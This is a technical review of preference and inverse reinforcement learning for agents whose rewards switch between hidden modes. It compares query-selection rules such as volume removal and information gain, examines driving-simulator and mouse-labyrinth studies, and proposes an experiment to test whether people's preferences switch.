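Removing the most volume means making the sum of squares as small as possible. The learner estimates each average from M samples of the weights, drawn by Metropolis–Hastings, and picks

q* = arg min_q Σ_a [ (1/M) Σ_n P(a | w⁽ⁿ⁾, β⁽ⁿ⁾, q) ]²,

where a runs over the four possible answer pairs and n over the samples. The search covers the context trajectory and both comparisons together. Basu and colleagues run it over a database of 10,000 randomly generated hierarchical queries. It looks only one query ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general.

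### Why the top-scoring question can be worthless

The sum of squares is smallest when all four answer pairs are equally likely, which happens if both options in each comparison are the same clip. The user then picks either option with probability 0.5 in every mode, whatever the weights, so each answer pair has probability 1/4. The sum of squares is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, which gives the query the maximum score of 0.75. But the answers multiply every candidate's probability by the same 1/4, so the belief is unchanged after rescaling.

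Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved this for single questions in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), and the argument extends directly to chains. A useful query can score much lower. Two lorry questions in a row help distinguish our switching driver from a person without modes who picks fast 26% of the time. If the two are equally likely, the average probabilities of the four answer pairs are 0.106, 0.154, 0.154 and 0.586, so the score is only 0.60.

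Random databases rarely contain exact duplicates, but near-duplicates have almost the same defect. Bıyık and Palan give the example of a household robot learning how fast a user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would have it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the range in half, but nobody can answer it reliably. Bıyık concludes that volume removal works in practice because searches tend to stop at a local optimum and miss the global one.

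A user with modes creates a second problem, which by our own derivation can arise even when the options aren't similar. Suppose we use the uniform matrix that Basu and colleagues used, and the learner already knows our driver's weights almost exactly. After a neutral clip the driver is equally likely to be calm or rushed, so two lorry questions produce each answer pair with probability 1/4. The query gets the top score even though there is almost nothing left to learn. The options are quite different and the driver finds each choice clear, so the answers are unpredictable only because the mode is unpredictable.

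### Information gain

Bıyık and Palan's alternative is to choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights the most. For reward dynamics, this information gain is

I(q) = (1/M) Σ_a Σ_n P(a | w⁽ⁿ⁾, β⁽ⁿ⁾, q) × log₂[ P(a | w⁽ⁿ⁾, β⁽ⁿ⁾, q) / P̄(a) ],

measured in bits. It needs the same probabilities as volume removal, so it costs about the same to compute. If the options are identical, every probability in the formula is 1/4, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0. Information gain can't be negative, so the query that volume removal ranks first comes last. The two lorry questions score 0.026 bits, which is small but consistent with the 40 or so queries that this test needed earlier.

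The formula can also be written as a difference:

I(q) = H(a) − E[H(a | w, β)].

H is entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answers, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For a user with a static reward, the second term measures how hard the question is to answer, since such a user's answer is uncertain only when the options are close in value. Maximising information gain therefore tends to produce easy questions.

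That link weakens when the user has modes. In the uniform-matrix example, the second term is at its maximum of 2 bits, although the driver's uncertainty within a mode is only 0.47 bits per answer. A system that selects queries by information gain would correctly reject this one because it teaches the system nothing, but the high second term doesn't mean that the driver would find it hard. A designer who wants easy questions for such a user would have to measure difficulty separately, within each mode.

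The learner also has to score the chain as a whole. Taken alone, every answer from Maya or Tom looks like a coin toss. But two comparisons in quick succession, A against B and then B against C, give 0.53 bits of information about which of them is answering, if each keeps the same mode with probability 0.9. A learner that scored comparisons one at a time would assign no value to either.

### The evidence from users with steady preferences

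Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four tasks: a simple linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They simulated 100 users, each with one random set of weights, and used both rules to choose from 500,000 candidate questions. Information gain led to faster learning in every task. It also led to fewer wrong answers, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 per user depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal.

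They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the physical robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, and rated after each one how easy the choice was. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal more often produced pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in driving and tossing. In those two tasks, participants also watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

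Adding an "about equal" button stops identical clips from getting the top score under volume removal. With the setting used in the simulations, a user shown identical clips presses the button 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time, so the three answers are no longer equally likely. The system learned faster with the button under both rules, but it still learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. The button wouldn't help with unpredictable modes, since the driver in that example has no reason to press it.

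*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the rules on the same four tasks and reaches the same conclusion, so it adds little independent evidence. More importantly, Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features before they started, to encourage consistent preferences. The study is therefore good evidence against volume removal only for people with steady preferences.

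### Has anyone tried it on users who switch?

No one seems to have published a test of information gain on Basu and colleagues' model. Bıyık says in his thesis that information gain could replace volume removal in that model, but the experiments he reports still use volume removal. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) call volume removal ill-posed and offer information gain among several alternatives in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning. They list support for rewards that change over time as future work.

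Two related models have been tested this way. One is the static mixture learned from rankings, which Bıyık tested on 75 simulated pairs of experts. In the spacecraft-landing task, choosing questions by information gain took about 35% less data than choosing them at random and 60% less than choosing them by volume removal, which did worse than random choice. In the banana task, it took about 25% less data than either.

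Jha and colleagues ran the closer test. Their simulated subject makes two-way choices by a logistic rule whose weights depend on a hidden state, and the state follows a Markov chain with an unknown transition matrix. They used three states, with parameters close to earlier estimates from mice. Over 1,000 trials, the errors in both the weights and the transition matrix fell faster when stimuli were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random. The method rarely chose very strong stimuli, because the subject responds to them the same way in all three states, so the response reveals almost nothing about the state.

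This suggests that information gain would also help with mode-switching rewards. But the simulated subject followed the fitted model exactly. Some of the benefit also doesn't require a model of the hidden states, because a selector that ignored them still beat random choice, since it too skipped the extreme stimuli. Finally, the stimuli had no effect on the transitions between states, so the test leaves out the context trajectory, which is the feature that distinguishes Basu and colleagues' queries.

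### Choosing the context trajectory

If the model is right that experience changes moods, the system can use the context trajectory to influence the mode. It can show a clip that makes a rare mode more likely, then ask about that mode. The table applies this to the opening problem of finding out what a rushed driver wants, using the driver's original matrix and one comparison per context clip.

| Context | Probability that the driver is rushed at the comparison | Answers needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
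|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.10 | 460 |
| Neutral clip | 0.20 | 150 |
| Cut-in | 0.34 | 64 |
| Driver certain to be rushed | 1.00 | 8 |

A cut-in more than halves the number of answers needed, though it falls far short of controlling the mode. The second comparison can do better because it can depend on the first answer. After a cut-in, our driver is rushed at the second comparison with probability 0.67 if the first answer was fast and 0.09 if it was slow. The designer has to prepare two versions of that comparison anyway, so the one that follows a fast answer can probe the rushed weights and the other can probe the calm ones. This wouldn't work under the uniform matrix, because the mode wouldn't persist from one comparison to the next.

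Volume removal is poorly suited to choosing contexts. Even under the uniform matrix, a cut-in is much more likely than a neutral clip to make the driver rushed. Yet volume removal scores a single comparison about the rushed driver almost the same after either clip, at 0.484 after the cut-in and 0.480 after the neutral clip. The information gain from that comparison is 0.082 bits after the cut-in and 0.030 bits after the neutral clip.

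All this assumes that the learner knows which clips provoke the driver, and that depends on β. At the start, cut-ins make the driver rushed in some of the learner's samples and calm in others, so it can't aim for a particular mode. It first has to learn β by comparing answers after different clips. Data from other people can help. In their user study, Basu and colleagues started the learner for each participant with a belief learned beforehand from 50 hierarchical queries. But even a well-chosen clip may not provoke anyone, and they doubt that their simulator was realistic enough to make people angry or frustrated.

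### What the questions cost the user

A context clip adds viewing time but produces no answer of its own. With ten-second clips, a comparison takes 20 seconds without a context and 30 seconds with one. In the example, the 150 answers without a provocation would take about 51 minutes of viewing, and the 64 answers after cut-ins about 32 minutes, so the extra clip saves time overall. It is unclear whether people would tolerate half an hour of being cut off.

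Bıyık and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, in the same units as information, which can reflect viewing time or difficulty. The system asks the question with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops when this difference is negative for every question. They prove that this is optimal because, for a static reward, waiting never increases the information a question is expected to provide. The Maya and Tom example violates this condition within a chain, where the second answer is valuable only because of the first. The proof still applies if each hierarchical query counts as one question and the context fully resets the mode, but the reset is only partial when moods persist.

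The total viewing time is the harder problem. The 50 queries behind Basu and colleagues' starting belief take about 42 minutes to view at 50 seconds each. Their simulations, in which active selection sped up the learning of one of the two modes, ran for 600 queries in some cases and 2,000 in others. A real person would need more than 8 hours to view 600 queries and nearly 28 hours to view 2,000.

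Computing the next question also takes time. Jha and colleagues' method needed up to 20 seconds per trial on a laptop, although running five sampling chains in parallel made it about five times faster. During a 20-second pause, our driver goes from rushed to calm with probability 0.35. A hierarchical query avoids pauses partway through, because the system can choose the context and both versions of the second comparison before the user starts watching.

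## What happened when the model was tested on simulated and real users?

Basu and colleagues recovered both modes of simulated users who followed the model exactly. When they tested ten real people, the two modes the learner found for each person were almost identical.

### Simulated users

Each simulated user had three lists of five weights: one list of reward weights for each of the two modes, and one list of switching weights (the difference between the two modes' β). Basu and colleagues knew these weights but did not give them to the learner. They scored each learned list by the cosine of the angle between it and the true list, averaged over the learner's samples. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They averaged every result over five simulated users.

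| Questions | How the learner chose them | Simulated users | Queries plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary features | At random | Error-free | 600 | All three lists converged towards the true weights |
| Driving, from a database of 10,000 | Actively or at random | Error-free | 600 | Active selection sped up the learning of one mode's reward weights |
| Driving, same database | Actively | Noisy | 2,000 | All three lists converged, but the switching weights did so slowly |
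| Driving, same database | Actively | In mode 1 either 39% or 60% of the time | 600 | Mode 1's reward weights converged faster at 60% |

These results show that the learner can separate two modes when its assumptions hold. A fairly high cosine would not be enough to show this, because a learner that failed to detect our driver's switching could still get one. If it gave both modes the same compromise weights, with progress and closeness equal in size and opposite in sign, it would score 0.89 against both the calm and the rushed weights. In the simulation with arbitrary features, where the researchers drew each mode's weights independently, a compromise would typically score about 0.71.

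The cosine also ignores the overall size of the weights in each list, which determines how consistently a user answers and how strongly experience affects the mode. Earlier we met a driver who has milder preferences than ours but reacts more strongly to provocation. If that driver's weights are rescaled versions of our driver's, the two have a cosine of 1 on all three lists, so we couldn't tell from a perfect score which driver the learner had found.

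The error-free users are an easier case. They always pick the option with the higher reward and always move to the more probable mode. With the uniform matrix, this makes the mode a fixed function of the last clip. Our driver, for example, would be rushed after every cut-in. A static reward with the last clip as an input could describe such a user exactly, so these two simulations don't test whether the learner can cope with a mode it can't work out from the clip.

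The noisy users do test this, because both their answers and their modes are random. The learner took longest to estimate the switching weights, which a static mixture lacks. This is unsurprising, because a clip affects the next answer only through the mode, and an answer gives little information about the mode if both modes favour the same option.

Faster learning of the more common mode is also to be expected. Over 600 queries, a user who is in mode 1 for 60% of the answers gives about 720 answers in that mode, compared with 470 for a user at 39%. Basu and colleagues describe this as a test of robustness because the learner kept assuming equal starting probabilities. However, they varied the shares by changing the users' reward dynamics, which the model can represent, so the test doesn't show how the learner would handle a user whose moods persist.

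The researchers predicted that active selection would speed up learning of the reward dynamics as a whole, but they reported a clear gain for only one of the three lists. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were five users per condition and no significance test.

### Ten people in a driving simulator

For the user study, Basu and colleagues started the learner with the belief from 50 general queries, so that it would begin with roughly legal driving and then adapt to each of the ten participants. They don't say how many questions each person answered at this stage.

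The participants then rated trajectories. In each round, they watched one clip intended to set their mode, followed by five possible continuations. Two continuations were optimised for the person's two learned sets of weights, two for perturbed versions of those weights, and one for random weights. Participants rated their agreement with "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale.

Users rated the trajectories from the learned weights highest, by a statistically significant margin, followed by those from the perturbed weights and then the random weights. So the learned weights captured something about how people like to be driven.

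These were weak comparisons, though. According to Bıyık, the perturbation added noise to each weight with a standard deviation of half the length of the whole weight vector. With five features, the perturbed weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.67 with the original weights, and the random weights about 0.22. The researchers limited the changes to weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so the perturbed weights were probably somewhat closer to the originals than this. A single static reward fitted to the same person's answers could easily have beaten both.

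The evidence for modes was much weaker. Each person's two sets of reward weights pointed in the same general direction and differed only slightly in size. Participants sometimes preferred the trajectory from one set and sometimes the trajectory from the other, but their choice did not depend significantly on their mode.

Basu and colleagues also compared the average reward of the trajectories in the database under each mode's weights. The two averages differed by 6% for the most consistent participant and 12% for the least. This gap is a poor measure of how different two modes are. Suppose someone gives speed a weight of 3 and smoothness a weight of 1 in one mode, and the reverse in the other. If the trajectories average 0.5 on both features, the average reward is 2 in both modes, even though the modes can lead to opposite choices between a fast trajectory and a smooth one. The similarity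 of the weights is better evidence that the learned modes were nearly the same.

### Did these people have only one mode?

The simplest explanation is that each participant had one set of preferences throughout the study. Basu and colleagues offer two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that legal driving covers only a small part of the space of possible rewards, so the learner used most of its questions to find that part and would have needed more to separate the modes within it. Another study in Bıyık's thesis gives this some support. Ten people each answered 150 comparisons in a similar driving simulator, and the learner fitted one static reward to each person's answers. Most of the learned rewards were very close to each other, except those of two people who accepted some collisions, one to avoid leaving the road and the other to keep up speed.

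But participants in the 2019 study differed widely in how much they cared about lane centres and the edges of the road. They agreed mainly on speed and distance from other cars, the features a rushed mood would be most likely to affect.

The other explanation, that the simulator wasn't realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated, is plausible and compatible with the simple one. If nobody became frustrated, the participants had only one mode during the study, but they might still switch modes on a real road.

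There is also a statistical explanation, which Basu and colleagues don't discuss. The rule that keeps the modes from swapping names relies on the switching weights, which were the slowest to converge in the simulations. If a short study leaves those weights uncertain, the names can still swap between the learner's samples. If the reported weights are averages over the samples, as they are elsewhere in Bıyık's thesis, the two modes could look nearly identical even for someone who switches between them.

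We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. Basu and colleagues still conclude that their simulations and user studies together demonstrate efficient learning of "dynamic preferences". Bıyık, reporting the same study three years later, more fairly calls the results inconclusive on whether people change their preferences in response to other drivers.

### What the study left out

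Basu and colleagues never fitted a static reward to the participants' answers, though they could have done so by running the same method with one mode instead of two. Each person's two modes were so similar that a static reward would probably have produced almost the same trajectories with a third as many weights.

The study also couldn't have found evidence of persistence, because the tested version uses the uniform matrix. Reordering the queries wouldn't change the fit.

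An appendix to Bıyık's thesis comes closest to the missing comparison, using data from the two ranking studies described earlier. Bıyık fitted a two-reward mixture and a single-reward baseline to 15 rankings, then measured the average log-probability of ten held-out rankings under each model.

| Task | Single-reward baseline | Two-reward mixture | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | −8.23 | −5.91 | 0.0000006 |
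| Banana on a shelf | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

The mixture was clearly better in the landing task, but the baseline was poor. The baseline added up the features of the top-ranked trajectory in each ranking and rescaled the result to a length of 1, ignoring the order of the other five. If the logarithms are natural, treating all 720 possible orders as equally likely would score −6.58, which is better than the baseline did on the landing task. A properly fitted static reward could have avoided scoring worse than guessing by making its weights smaller. Since the experimenters had created the modes, even beating a properly fitted baseline wouldn't show that individuals switch modes on their own.

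### Have there been any later tests?

No one seems to have published a later study that fits a reward model with Markov switching to people's answers to preference queries, for robots or for language models. (Economists have fitted choice models with switching tastes to records of travel and shopping, but there the researcher observes choices and doesn't design the questions.)

Recent work on language models comes close to modeling users who switch between hidden modes. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), the chatbot updates its estimate of the user's type after each response, but the method assumes that the type stays fixed throughout the conversation. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the system updates a list of numbers representing the user during the conversation. That paper's evaluation used only users simulated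 by a language model, and it acknowledges that these may be unrealistically patient or apply their preferences too mechanically.

*Know You Before You Speak* (2026) is closest in structure to Basu and colleagues' 2019 model. Its system, PUMA, keeps a probability distribution over the user's hidden state and learns how its replies change that state, much as clips change the mode in the 2019 model. On benchmarks for counselling and motivational interviewing, PUMA improved long-term conversation outcomes and predicted the next state more reliably. But the benchmarks included labels for the hidden states, and PUMA did not have to learn separate reward functions from comparisons.

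*HorizonBench* (2026) tests language models as reward models for users whose preferences change between conversations. A model reads the user's history and scores possible responses without being told what has changed. The histories are artificial because a real conversation could fit several sequences of preferences, so no one could establish the correct answer. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a model tracks changes built into the histories, but not how often real preferences change or whether they return to an earlier state.

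### An experiment that would settle it

Because real users' states are unknown, researchers can test predictions of their answers instead. In a suitable study, each participant would answer about 200 comparisons in one sitting, with 50 held out for testing. With two ten-second clips per comparison, this would take a little over an hour. Basu and colleagues recommend settings in which every reward function is sensible and personal taste matters more. Music or the style of a chatbot's replies might be suitable. Some comparisons would follow a clip intended to change the participant's mood. Unlike in a hierarchical query, the comparisons wouldn't continue from earlier choices, so the researchers could put them in any order.

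Each model would predict every held-out answer from the clips and answers that came before it. The important comparisons are these:

| Model that predicts better | Model that predicts worse | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Static reward with the last clip as a feature | Plain static reward | Recent experience affects preferences |
| Persistent modes | Static reward with the last clip as a feature | Earlier answers give extra information about present preferences |
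| Persistent modes, answers in true order | Persistent modes, answers shuffled | The gain comes from the order of the answers and not from having more weights |
| Persistent modes | One set of preferences with two levels of care | Preferences change, and not just attention |

For the shuffled control, the researchers would swap comparisons, along with their answers, only if they followed the same kind of clip, and then refit the model. This preserves the effect of the clips but removes any persistence. If the persistent model still does better than the static one after shuffling, its advantage doesn't come from tracking moods.

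The last comparison in the table is needed because people get tired. Someone who alternates between answering carefully and carelessly will make runs of odd choices, and a two-mode model will fit these choices well by giving one mode weights close to zero. Preferences may also drift during the session. *Dynamic models incorporating individual heterogeneity* notes that learning, fatigue and boredom can change people's preferences in conjoint analysis, a market-research method in which people judge many product descriptions in a row. The static models should therefore include the question number as a feature that interacts with the others, and mood-changing clips should appear both early and late in the session.

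The models may differ only slightly in accuracy. For our driver, a static reward predicts 74% of answers correctly, and a persistent model that has the right parameters and uses the last two answers predicts 80%. The probabilities that the models assign are more informative than accuracy. On 50 held-out answers, the persistent model would typically give the observed sequence about 80 times the probability that the static reward would. A model with estimated parameters would do less well, and 150 answers from one person may be too few to estimate them. The researchers could first fit one model to all the participants and then adapt it to each of them, as Zhu and colleagues did with their mice. They should also try one, two and three modes, since Bıyık considers it unrealistic to assume that a designer knows how many modes a person has.

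Finally, the participants should do a second session with modes the researchers control. This session could use the two landing instructions from the ranking study, but each instruction would apply for several questions before a random switch. As before, the learner wouldn't see the instructions. If the learner recovers these modes but modeling modes doesn't improve its results in the free session, the participants probably had only one mode in that setting. If it can't recover the instructed modes, the sessions were too short to tell how many modes the participants had.

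## Do preferences change in steps, and is a Markov chain the right account?

Basu and colleagues' user study did not settle whether real people's preferences switch at all. Records of behaviour are much richer than answers to queries. Sheng and colleagues, for example, used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a maze for seven hours, a total of 119,000 steps. With that much data, researchers can compare accounts of how preferences change. A preference might jump between a few modes or shift gradually from one to another. If it jumps, the chance of a jump might depend only on the present mode, as in a Markov chain, or on a longer history.

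### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It has to allow for actions that pay off later. A mouse that turns left at a junction may not care for left turns, but there may be water three junctions further on. The method therefore gives each action a long-run value,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

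where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The mouse then picks actions by the softmax choice rule, with Q in place of the reward. The learner searches for the r that makes the recorded actions most probable.

Behaviour is more ambiguous than answers to comparisons. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or may just dislike A. The ambiguity is greater if the reward can change over time. Their analysis implies that any behaviour can then be explained perfectly by setting the reward for each action, at each moment, to the logarithm of the probability of taking it. To learn anything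 useful, a researcher has to assume something about how rewards change, for example that they change smoothly, rarely, or according to a Markov chain. The finding that preferences change in steps can therefore come partly from the assumption.

Most of the subjects in this research are mice, simulated agents, or robot arms steered by people, and the studies didn't ask any of them for a preference. Behaviour can also change without a change in reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each action fully determines the next state, a basic switching-reward model reduces to an autoregressive hidden Markov model. Neuroscientists have long used such models, which contain no reward function, to describe how an animal moves in each mode. In that setting, good predictions are evidence for modes of behaviour, and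 the rewards are an interpretation of those modes.

### Smooth change against sudden switches

Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced in 2022, assumes drift. It has a few goal maps, each of which gives every location a value, and the reward at time t is a weighted sum of them:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k(t) × u_k(s).

Here u_k is the k-th goal map and α_k(t) is its weight. Each weight follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a small random change. A mouse could shift gradually from wanting water to wanting to go home, with mixtures of the two in between.

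The hierarchical inverse Q-learning of Zhu and colleagues, the Markov-switching method described earlier, allows no mixtures. The mouse is always in exactly one mode.

Zhu and colleagues first compared the two methods on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 cells. The agent sets out for the far corner. Whenever it hits a barrier, it changes its goal with probability 0.3, either giving up and heading back to the start or setting out again. If it is still in the grid at the eighth step, it gives up with probability 0.5. The switching method predicted held-out behaviour better and closely matched how often the agent had given up by each step. The drift method overestimated that frequency early on and underestimated it after the eighth step. Allowing the weights to change faster made little difference once there were enough data.

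The results for the learned rewards were less one-sided. Zhu and colleagues used the true reward to calculate the long-run value of the agent's own behaviour and of acting on the learned reward, and took the squared difference as the error. The switching method's error was 5.6 when the agent was heading for the goal and 6.4 when it had given up. With a well-chosen smoothness setting, the drift method's error was only 3.0 when the agent was heading for the goal, but the method did badly once the agent had given up.

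An agent programmed to switch in steps will suit a model with steps. The two methods also differed in more than how they model changing rewards. With one reward function each, neither could represent any change, yet the switching method still predicted better. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its solver, which calculates the reward directly from a system of equations. The solver presumably also explains some of the method's lead with two modes.

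Other differences also favoured the switching method. Ke and colleagues note that the drift method needs trajectories that are already similar or have been sorted into clusters. This puts it at a disadvantage when agents change goals at different times, whether the changes are sudden or gradual. Zhu and colleagues also chose among ten runs of their own method using the held-out data, which somewhat inflates its score.

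A test by Shehab and colleagues suggests how much such practical matters count. They simulated an agent whose weights followed a random walk, as the drift method assumes, and measured how well each learned reward predicted the agent's behaviour in two new grids. Higher scores are better, and the true reward scored −1.25 in the first grid and −1.22 in the second. The drift method did worse than a static reward in the first grid (−1.35 against −1.32) and better in the second (−1.28 against −1.33). The drift method had far fewer demonstrations, because it was too slow to use them all, and the researchers gave the static method the true features. Still, if the drift method can do worse than a static reward even when preferences drift, then a switching model doing better than the drift method is only weak evidence that preferences change in steps.

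### Twenty mice in a labyrinth

The same comparison on real animals used 20 mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had water. Ten of the mice were short of water and ten were not. The researchers fitted each method to 200 trajectories from the thirsty group and 207 from the other, holding out a fifth of each set.

For the thirsty mice, adding modes greatly improved the switching method's predictions, while adding goal maps barely helped the drift method. This is better evidence for steps than the overall scores, because it compares each method with a simpler version of itself, using the same solver. Two modes gave the best trade-off between fit and complexity. In one, the mice headed straight for the water. In the other, which Zhu and colleagues call "tired", they went back to the entrance and stayed there. The mice tended to stay in whichever mode they were in, but they were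 more likely to switch from the water-seeking mode to the tired one than the reverse.

The other group had an "exploring" mode and a "tired" mode. At each step, exploring mice were more likely to switch modes than to stay, so by our arithmetic the average exploring spell lasted less than two steps, which is very short for a mood. Tired mice tended to stay tired until the end of the trajectory.

If most mice change mode once and rarely change back, the data provide little evidence about whether the modes follow a chain that moves back and forth. A single change of goal at a random time in each mouse would produce much the same data. It is also hard to tell from the published curves whether each mouse changed suddenly or gradually, because the curves average over all the trajectories. In the thirsty group, the average probability of being thirsty falls gradually, which would happen if mice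 switched suddenly at different times or if each mouse lost interest gradually.

### Modes that come back

The third data set is better for studying repeated switches. Nine thirsty mice chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and had chosen correctly in 75% of the last 15, the water moved to the other spout. Zhu and colleagues let each mode's reward depend on the mouse's last three choices and their results, and reported three modes.

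| Mode | What the mouse did | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stayed after a win and usually switched after an error | 86% |
| Disengaged | Tended to stay after a win but chose at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Switched sides whatever the last result | 56% |

Exploration lasted only a few trials and came mostly after the water had moved. The other two modes could each last many trials. Models with several modes predicted held-out choices much better than a model with one. The researchers did not run the drift method on this task, so the comparison shows that behaviour changed but not whether it changed in steps.

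These mice also probably didn't change what they wanted. They were thirsty and working for water in all three modes, but how they used the last result changed. A disengaged mouse looks more like an inattentive one than one with different tastes. Researchers studying people would also have trouble telling inattention from a change in preferences, so the experiment proposed earlier includes a model with one set of preferences and two levels of care.

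Beyond these experiments, the usual evidence for steps is *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, a second 2022 study led by Ashwood, who had also proposed the drift method. Zhu and colleagues cite the study for the proposal that humans switch between discrete strategies too. In a perceptual decision, though, the subject judges what it sees, and there is a correct answer. A strategy is a way of reaching that answer, so switching strategies doesn't imply switching preferences.

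### Does the chain need a longer memory?

The transition matrix in Zhu and colleagues' model is fixed, so an animal's surroundings can't affect when it switches. Ke and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic. A mouse that has just drunk is likely to look for something else to do, while one that has been away from the water for a while may be getting thirsty again. Their model, SWIRL, lets the probability of the next mode depend on both the animal's current mode and its location. This is close to Basu and colleagues' idea that the last trajectory influences which mode the user enters. SWIRL also lets the reward within each mode depend on the previous location, so arriving at the water can be worth more than staying there.

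Ke and colleagues tested these two additions separately on a simulated agent that alternated between seeking water and going home. They generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps and held out a fifth. Every version with modes predicted better than the model with a single reward. Only the versions with location-dependent switching reliably identified the agent's mode, and only the version with both additions recovered the rewards accurately. The simulated agent had both kinds of dependence, so this test mainly shows what a plain Markov chain misses when they exist. Ke and colleagues also report that the full model did better than models without history on two sets of real animal data.

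SWIRL handles history by treating each combination of recent locations as a separate state. With 127 locations, combining the current location with one previous location gives 127² = 16,129 states. PRISM, a model by Sheng and colleagues, avoids this growth by using the recurrent neural network described earlier.

To test it, they simulated an agent with a hidden frustration counter that goes up by one each time the agent hits a barrier. The agent has a 15% chance of switching goals at the first barrier, and the chance rises by 15 percentage points with each further barrier, up to 90%. The counter resets when the agent switches. A Markov chain with only the two goals as modes can't represent this, because an agent that has hit two barriers is in the same mode as one that has hit none.

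| Model | Value error, heading for the goal | Value error, after giving up |
|---|---|---|
| One static reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Markov switching | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Recurrent network | 2.40 | 5.60 |

The recurrent network predicted held-out behaviour best, but the Markov model came close, even in a world designed to make it fail. Sheng and colleagues write that their network has the lowest value error in both modes, but in their figures the static reward has a lower error on the goal. The network's error is lower than the Markov model's by 0.1 in one mode and 0.5 in the other, and it varied by about 0.4 between repeats.

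A Markov chain with more modes could also represent the counter. "Heading for the goal after one barrier" and "heading for the goal after two" could be separate modes with the same reward, much like the "irritated" mode suggested earlier for the driver. The chance of switching would have to depend on hitting a barrier, as it can in SWIRL and in Basu and colleagues' model. Sheng and colleagues tested only a fixed chain with two modes.

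### Two scores from the same labyrinth

On held-out recordings of the thirsty mice, PRISM averaged a log-probability of −0.65 per action and SWIRL averaged −0.73, so PRISM typically gave the action a mouse took about 8% more probability than SWIRL did. Choosing at random among the four actions would score −1.39.

We treat this gap with caution. PRISM's network takes the mouse's current location and action as input when it assigns the mode, and the model then uses that mode to predict the same action. Sheng and colleagues don't explain how their held-out score allows for this. Our driver example shows how much it could matter. Suppose a network was given each answer and labelled the driver rushed after every fast one and calm after every slow one. The model would then give every answer a probability of 0.9.

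| Model of the driver | Average log-probability per answer |
|---|---|
| Static reward | −0.57 |
| Persistent modes, using the last two answers | −0.48 |
| Perfect knowledge of the mode | −0.33 |
| Network that has already seen the answer | −0.11 |

The last model would score far better than one with perfect knowledge of the mode, even though it predicts nothing. We don't know that this problem greatly affects PRISM's score. The network had to use the same few modes for all 127 locations, and a penalty discouraged it from changing modes at every step. But a comparison in which the network saw only earlier actions would be much more convincing.

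This comparison also leaves out the Markov model, which Sheng and colleagues ran only on the frustration task. Zhu and colleagues fit that model to the same mice, but they divided the recordings into different trajectories, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. The labyrinth result therefore can't show how much a longer memory adds to a Markov chain. When Sheng and colleagues added a direct link from each mode to the next in preliminary experiments, the log-likelihood stayed about the same and the reward maps were harder to interpret.

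Their last data set, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people steering a robot arm to move objects. The researchers sorted the camera images into 2,048 types and the arm's movements into 32. With four modes, the model divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. The divisions were consistent across objects and settings.

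This is the closest any of these studies comes to human behaviour, but the modes are stages of a task. Someone who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to a shelf wants the cup on the shelf the whole time. A static reward could explain all these stages if its features included the cup's position and whether the gripper was holding it.

### Accounts without hidden steps

Some researchers think dividing behaviour into modes is a mistake. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object that it imposes artificial boundaries on behaviour that changes gradually and can't represent two tendencies at once. A mouse grooming its side, for example, is both grooming and turning. They instead model behaviour as a weighted combination of reusable components, with weights that can change smoothly over time.

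Three of the team, including Ke, also worked on SWIRL, and the two positions are compatible. Wang and colleagues still assume that a mouse in a maze switches among strategies with different rewards, and they use smoothly changing weights for the movements of a mouse roaming freely in a cage. Goals could change in steps even though movements change gradually. The team's objection about combinations matters more for preference learning, because a driver can be somewhat rushed, and a two-mode model can represent this only as uncertainty about which mode the driver is in.

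Continuous weights can also change quickly. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe someone waiting in line for food who at first cares about fairness, then grows hungry and short of time and decides to cut in. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference, estimates continuous priority weights from the last few states, so the estimate can change sharply after a sudden event. In a simulated maze with changing deadlines, hazards and energy costs, an agent using the method reached the goal in 59% of episodes, while none of the standard alternatives reached it in more than about 1%.

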